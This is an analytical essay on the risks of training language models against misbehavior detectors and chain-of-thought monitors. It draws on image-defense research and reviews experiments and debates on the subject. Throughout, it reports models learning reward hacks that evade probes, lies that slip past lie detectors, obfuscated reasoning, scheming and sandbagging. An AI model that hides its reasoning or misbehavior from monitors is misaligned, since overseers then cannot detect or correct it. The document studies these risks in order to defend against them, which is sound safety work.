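The two cases are closer if we compare the defense to the model and the attack to the detector, because both the defense and the model then look better in testing than they are. In 2018, researchers tested defenses by attacking them, and obfuscated gradients hid the defenses' weaknesses from the attacks. In the detector case, a developer tests a model with a detector, and the model's misbehavior gets past it.

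Obfuscated misbehavior is harder to confirm than obfuscated gradients. A researcher who suspects a broken gradient can build a better attack, and if it works, anyone can see that the classifier has labeled a cat as a dog. Building a better misbehavior detector gives less certain evidence, because its flags may be false alarms, and if it flags nothing, the developer still doesn't know whether the model misbehaved.

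Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found in 2017 that some classifiers learn to break the gradient during training. These classifiers are a closer precedent for detectors than the 2018 defenses, because a weak test inside the training procedure produced the fault without anyone designing it. The remedy was to add adversarial examples that training could not weaken.

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector had similar protection because it always read the original model's internal numbers. The trained model still learned to tell lies that the less sensitive versions of the detector missed. Freezing a detector prevents training from damaging it but doesn't remove the blind spots it already had.

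### The developer as a second optimizer

Anyone who keeps whatever passes a test is optimizing against it, even if the training procedure never uses the test. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers of image defenses commonly tested their defenses with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defense. A designer who tries several ideas and publishes the one that survives such an attack is partly selecting for ideas that the attack is poorly suited to breaking.

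AI developers can do the same with detectors. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) repeats a joke by the researcher Davidad, in which Frog puts a model's chain of thought in a box that keeps gradients away from it. Toad points out that "there is still selection pressure". Mowshowitz concludes that a developer puts pressure on the chain of thought whenever information from a monitor affects any model in any way.

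Choosing among finished models by their detector scores also puts pressure on the detector, but much less than training against it does. Choosing the best of 32 models uses at most five bits of information from the detector, because 2⁵ is 32, whereas a detector in the reward scores every attempt throughout training. Even after image researchers had selected models on the same test images for about a decade, the ranking of the models hardly changed on new images.

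The image benchmarks may make selection look safer than it is with detectors. Most of the benchmarks' labels were correct, but a detector can consistently miss one kind of misbehavior, and repeated selection could gradually favor models that misbehave in that way.

### Four lessons from schools and image defenses

**A detector's accuracy before a model is trained against it is a poor guide to its accuracy afterward.** Zhou and Tao required each detector to reach an AUROC of at least 0.65 on answers from an earlier model before they would train against it (guessing gives 0.5). Three detectors passed, and a fourth, a language-model judge, was excluded because it scored 0.505.

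| Detector | AUROC before training | Hacks in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.775 | 95.3%, 96.1%, 96.9% |
| Early decisions, five points checked | 0.751 | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| Early decisions, one point checked | 0.732 | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |

The detector with the best entry score had the worst results, but this is weak evidence. The probe failed because Zhou and Tao applied it at a different place in the text during training, and three runs are too few to rank the other two detectors. The variation within each of the last two rows is better evidence, because the three runs in each row started with the same detector accuracy.

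None of these detectors was very accurate, and FAR.AI's results with better ones are more encouraging. Cundy and Gleave's model became mostly honest when trained with a very sensitive detector and mostly dishonest when trained with a weak one. Initial accuracy therefore helped predict how honest the model would become, but it was much less reliable for predicting how well the detector would work after training. Even detectors that had caught 99% of lies missed many from the trained models. A developer can reasonably reject a detector that does badly on an accuracy test, but a high score doesn't prove that the detector is good enough to train with.

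**The check has to be something the training does not optimize.** Zhou and Tao could tell their runs apart only by running the programs on hidden tests. In the three runs with the least hacking, 70% to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the other runs. They also read 90 of the failed programs from the better runs and judged 88 to be genuine attempts with mistakes.

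A check is harder to keep separate from training in a language model than from test preparation in a school. Teachers who drill pupils for a state test don't change the questions on the national one. A model uses the same weights to produce the answers that training rewards and the reasoning that a developer has set aside for checking, so rewarding the answers can also change the reasoning.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that models learned to obfuscate their reasoning even when the monitor used in training saw only their outputs. The paper describes two causes and proposes a countermeasure for each. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, a model's answer depends partly on the reasoning before it, so safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training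 then reinforces both. Leaving a detector out of the reward is necessary to keep it as an independent check, but it may not be enough.

**Disagreement between measures is a warning.** In Zhou and Tao's experiment, the three models trained against the probe scored almost zero on it, which suggested no hacking, but their median score on the measure of early decisions was 1, its maximum. At least 95% of their answers were hacks. The median was also 1 for a model trained with no detector, which hacked 98% of the time. The measure of early decisions was thus informative about models that had not been trained against it, but its median was zero in all six runs that trained against it.

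Agreement between measures is less informative, especially when the measures are similar. For the models trained against early decisions, Zhou and Tao repeated the measurement at a point in the reasoning that training had not used. The new score followed the old one and did no better at separating runs with little hacking from runs with a lot.

Disagreements are also harder to interpret with detectors than with images. With images, an attacker who knows more should never do worse than one who knows less, so when that happens, the attack must be at fault. Two detectors can disagree because one has missed misbehavior or because the other is producing false alarms. Aether Research saw a shift toward false alarms when a held-out monitor began giving honest answers higher suspicion scores. Someone has to check a sample of the answers to tell which explanation is right.

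**Adding weak measures may not help.** The best evidence comes from image defenses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a detector that compared a classifier's answers on an image and on two simplified copies. Reducing the number of brightness levels in one copy removed small changes to many pixels, and smoothing the other removed large changes to a few. The detector's designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on handwritten digits against attackers unaware of it.

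He and colleagues first attacked each simplification separately. The table gives the average distortion (the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images) that an attack needed.

| Simplification | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |

Warren He and colleagues tested a detector that reduced the number of brightness levels in a photograph and also smoothed it. Reducing the brightness levels made the attack harder, though people still could not see the changes it made to the photographs. Smoothing did not help at all, and the detector that used both methods was not much harder to beat than one that only reduced brightness levels. The team then combined three detectors from separate research groups, and an attack needed hardly more distortion to evade all three than to evade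 the strongest. This may be because adversarial examples designed for one detector often evaded others too.

They used only 100 images from each collection and three combined defenses. *CARE* (2024), a later study of security applications, reviewed mixed results from other teams and found it unclear whether combining classifiers makes a system more robust. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

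Combining weak tests works well when nobody is searching for a way past them. Suppose a model could cheat in 100 ways, and each of two detectors misses 10 of them, chosen independently at random. On average, only one way gets past both. A model that picks a way at random is caught about 99% of the time, but an optimizer that finds the way past both is never caught. The second detector helps against optimization only if it makes that way hard to find.

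It is unclear how often this would be true for language models. OpenAI, FAR.AI, Aether Research and Zhou and Tao each trained a model against one detector at a time, so their experiments don't show what happens with several. Aether's results suggest that the monitor's quality matters, since models rarely evaded a strong monitor and often evaded weak ones.

### How training differs from a teacher or an attacker

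**Gradient descent can produce detector evasion without intention or knowledge.** A teacher who coaches pupils has studied the test, and an attacker has studied the defense, but Zhou and Tao never told their model its score or which detector it faced. Training made attempts with a high total reward more common, and some of those were hacks with a low detector score.

Some of the older safeguards therefore don't transfer. Bevan and Hood advised leaving some details of the monitoring uncertain, which can restrain a person who fears getting caught. This uncertainty does little against training, because the rewards shape the model regardless of what it believes about them. A developer also can't deter gradient descent by punishing a few models, the way the firings in Chicago may have deterred teachers.

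This difference may shrink as models become more capable. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned against treating "don't optimize against the CoT" as a complete solution, because a sufficiently smart deceptive model could choose to keep its deception out of its reasoning anyway. Such a model would be more like Harold Shipman, who seemed to change his behavior when he thought he was under suspicion.

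**Training against a detector may not find the worst ways past it.** Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They could run thousands of steps on a single image and invent a new method when the old one failed. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward only what the model actually tries.

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of evading a detector. The chance of at least one evasion is about 10% in 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% in 100,000. A detector that would fail a worst-case test could therefore survive a short training run but fail in a longer one, so developers should be careful about applying reassuring results from small experiments to large ones. Finding an evasion may also depend less on chance if the penalty passes the detector's gradient to the model, because the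 gradient directly indicates how to lower the score.

The outcome of training against a detector can be far from the worst case. In FAR.AI's experiment, the highest-reward strategy was to tell only lies that the detector missed, but with sensitive detectors the model mostly told the truth.

**Stopping misbehavior may be easier to learn than fooling the detector.** An attacker who wants a classifier to call a cat a dog has to fool it, but a model can lower a detector's score either by fooling the detector or by no longer misbehaving. Mowshowitz, who firmly opposes training on monitors, accepts that fooling the monitor is harder to find than not cheating. On this account, a model under a little pressure learns to stop hacking, and it learns to hack undetected only under much more. OpenAI's penalized model fits that description, since the penalty did no visible harm until about a quarter of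 the way through training.

How easy it is to be honest depends on the starting point and the task. Cundy and Gleave note that their models had already learned to be honest before the experiment, and that results might differ for models that hadn't. They also penalized the model for drifting from its starting point. In Aether's programming tasks, the model could earn the reward honestly only some of the time, because it could not solve all the problems. Schools have a similar difficulty, since practicing old questions often raises scores faster than teaching mathematics well.

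**Developers can reset and copy a model.** A developer can save a model before training, then train one copy with a penalty and another without it, whereas Chicago could not repeat a school year with the same pupils under a different policy. Google used this advantage when it compared its accidental run with a corrected one.

*v and v takes on pacing the frontier*, by an engineer who spent decades verifying computer chips and self-driving cars, proposes that developers routinely respond to an incident by going back to the point where training went wrong, trying a better method, checking it under severe pressure, and repeating until the result is good enough.

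The check in this loop has to be reliable, and each repetition also selects for models that pass it. Because of random variation, Zhou and Tao got very different models from identical settings, so a single successful repeat would not prove that a fix worked. They note that even if all three runs under one penalty led to hacking and none under another did, the statistical test would give a *p*-value of 0.1, which is too high for most researchers to accept as proof of a difference. Resetting is an advantage, but using it properly with large models is expensive.

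**Researchers have no list of correct answers about why a model acted as it did.** By contrast, they know which animal is in each picture, and hidden tests can show whether a program works. Several of the best detector experiments avoided the question of motives by studying behavior that a computer could check, so they are weakest as evidence about motives.

*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety organization Redwood Research, responds to OpenAI's account of a training error. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review considers a hypothetical model that reveals misaligned goals in 0.1% of its reasoning and gets a lower reward each time the affected grader reads that reasoning. This would happen in about 15 attempts in a million (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake). The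 model might learn to stop mentioning those goals without otherwise changing its reasoning in any important way, and its overall monitorability score would stay the same.

OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood adds that the staff may have read enough of the reasoning to know it had not happened. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a good average score on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about a rare and serious problem.

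### Whether to train on detectors at all

Mowshowitz argues that developers should reward a model only for its final output, never for how it got there or for what a tool detects about its thinking. Developers use those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving, and he thinks training on them would destroy that ability where developers need it most. He also doubts that updating the monitor during training would make much difference.

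The rule is clear, which helps when a company is in a hurry, but it is hard to follow. According to Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to training signals and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had already affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's attempts. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training.

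Companies also have reasons to break the rule on purpose. Mowshowitz points out that users like to see a model's reasoning, which gives companies a motive to make it presentable, and that long reasoning costs money. He suggests that companies show users a summary when the full reasoning is unsuitable, instead of training the model to write something nicer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a softer version of the rule in an issue brief: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'". The Forum also asks companies to develop and publish tests of how well others can monitor a model's reasoning.

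If training on outputs alone can obfuscate a model's reasoning, even a developer who follows the rule perfectly might lose a working detector. That possibility doesn't weaken the argument against deliberately adding more pressure.

Some researchers would allow training on detectors that are accurate and have different weaknesses. Developers already train on imperfect measures whenever they reward answers that a person or another model prefers, so they have to decide which measures to use. If every easy way to evade one detector triggers another, behaving honestly may be the easiest way to satisfy them all. Cundy and Gleave's recommendations are broadly consistent with this view, although they also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training.

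In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) defends research on one form of the idea. Nanda, who works on interpreting models' internal activity, doesn't know whether training the most advanced models with such methods would do more good than harm. But he thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out, because the methods could plausibly be very helpful. His view is compatible with keeping them out of released models for now.

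Requiring varied detectors in training is difficult because developers need the same variety to check the model. If they have five good detectors with different blind spots and train on all five, they may get a better model but have no independent way to tell whether they did. If they hold two back, they have to hope that the pressure from training on the other three doesn't spread to those two. The results of He and colleagues are also a reason not to substitute five mediocre detectors for one good one.

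A third view is that the decision depends on the benefits and drawbacks of training. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* considers schemers, which are misaligned models that hide their aims. It divides the models that a training process might produce into aligned models, schemers that the monitor catches and schemers that it misses, with probabilities *A*, *W* and *S* respectively. Assuming that training eliminates the schemers that the monitor catches, the question is what replaces them.

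The answer depends on *R*, the factor by which training changes the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers. After training,

probability of an undetected schemer = *S* / (*S* + *R* × *A*).

This is no higher than before if

*R* ≥ 1 + *W*/*A*.

In the post's example, the monitor catches 60% of a developer's trial models, and the developer assumes that another 10% are undetected schemers. That leaves 30% aligned, so *R* has to be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3, or 3.

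| | Aligned | Schemer the monitor catches | Schemer the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the monitor | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After training, *R* = 0.1 | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| After training, *R* = 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| After training, *R* = 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

When *R* is 1, training makes an aligned model much more likely, but it also makes an undetected schemer more likely. According to the post, the second effect is decisive because undetected schemers are the most dangerous models. MacDermott's hypothetical test, which training could easily defeat, corresponds to an *R* of 0.1 because training raised the number of undetected misaligned models from 90 to 900 without adding any aligned ones.

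Surprisingly, the condition implies that developers should be more cautious about training when the monitor catches more of their models. If it caught only 10% of them and 80% were aligned, *R* would need to be 1.125. This implication applies when the detected schemers come from many separately trained models. Many examples from a single model may be useful training data.

The threshold also depends on what the developer would do instead of training on the monitor. A reader of the post pointed out that discarding every model the monitor catches and training again gives the same result as *R* = 1, as long as the runs are independent. In the example, a developer who would otherwise keep a detected schemer under guard should demand an *R* of 3. A developer who would otherwise retrain until a model passed and then release it already faces a 25% risk of an undetected schemer. For that developer,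 training on the monitor would lower the risk whenever *R* is above 1, but they would lose the monitor as an independent check.

The post allows exceptions in both directions. A developer might leave a schemer untrained to show others that the danger is real, or to estimate how often future models will scheme. A developer with strong safeguards might accept a higher risk of undetected scheming to make attacks less frequent. A developer might also accept that risk if it is about to hand over so much control that even a detectable schemer would be disastrous. The post also says developers should ideally use the monitor's findings to correct the training process before they consider training on them.

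The main objection is that nobody knows *R*. The post suggests training against some monitors and measuring the result with others, but concedes that this would give no guarantee about situations the monitors didn't cover. One commenter doubted that developers could find enough monitors with unrelated weaknesses to do even this, and recommended keeping monitors as far from training as possible. The commenter also worried about incentives, because a company could train against its most obvious detector until it showed nothing wrong and then easily declare success, and critics would struggle to prove otherwise.

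In reply, the post's author argued that this is too strict for frequent failures that do little harm individually, such as a model quietly putting in less effort than it could. Developers learn little from seeing the same failure again, and removing it would let them rely on the model more, including for safety research. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on training against one kind of failure not affecting the other. Training against a laziness detector could also teach a model to hide more serious problems, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes this kind of spread.
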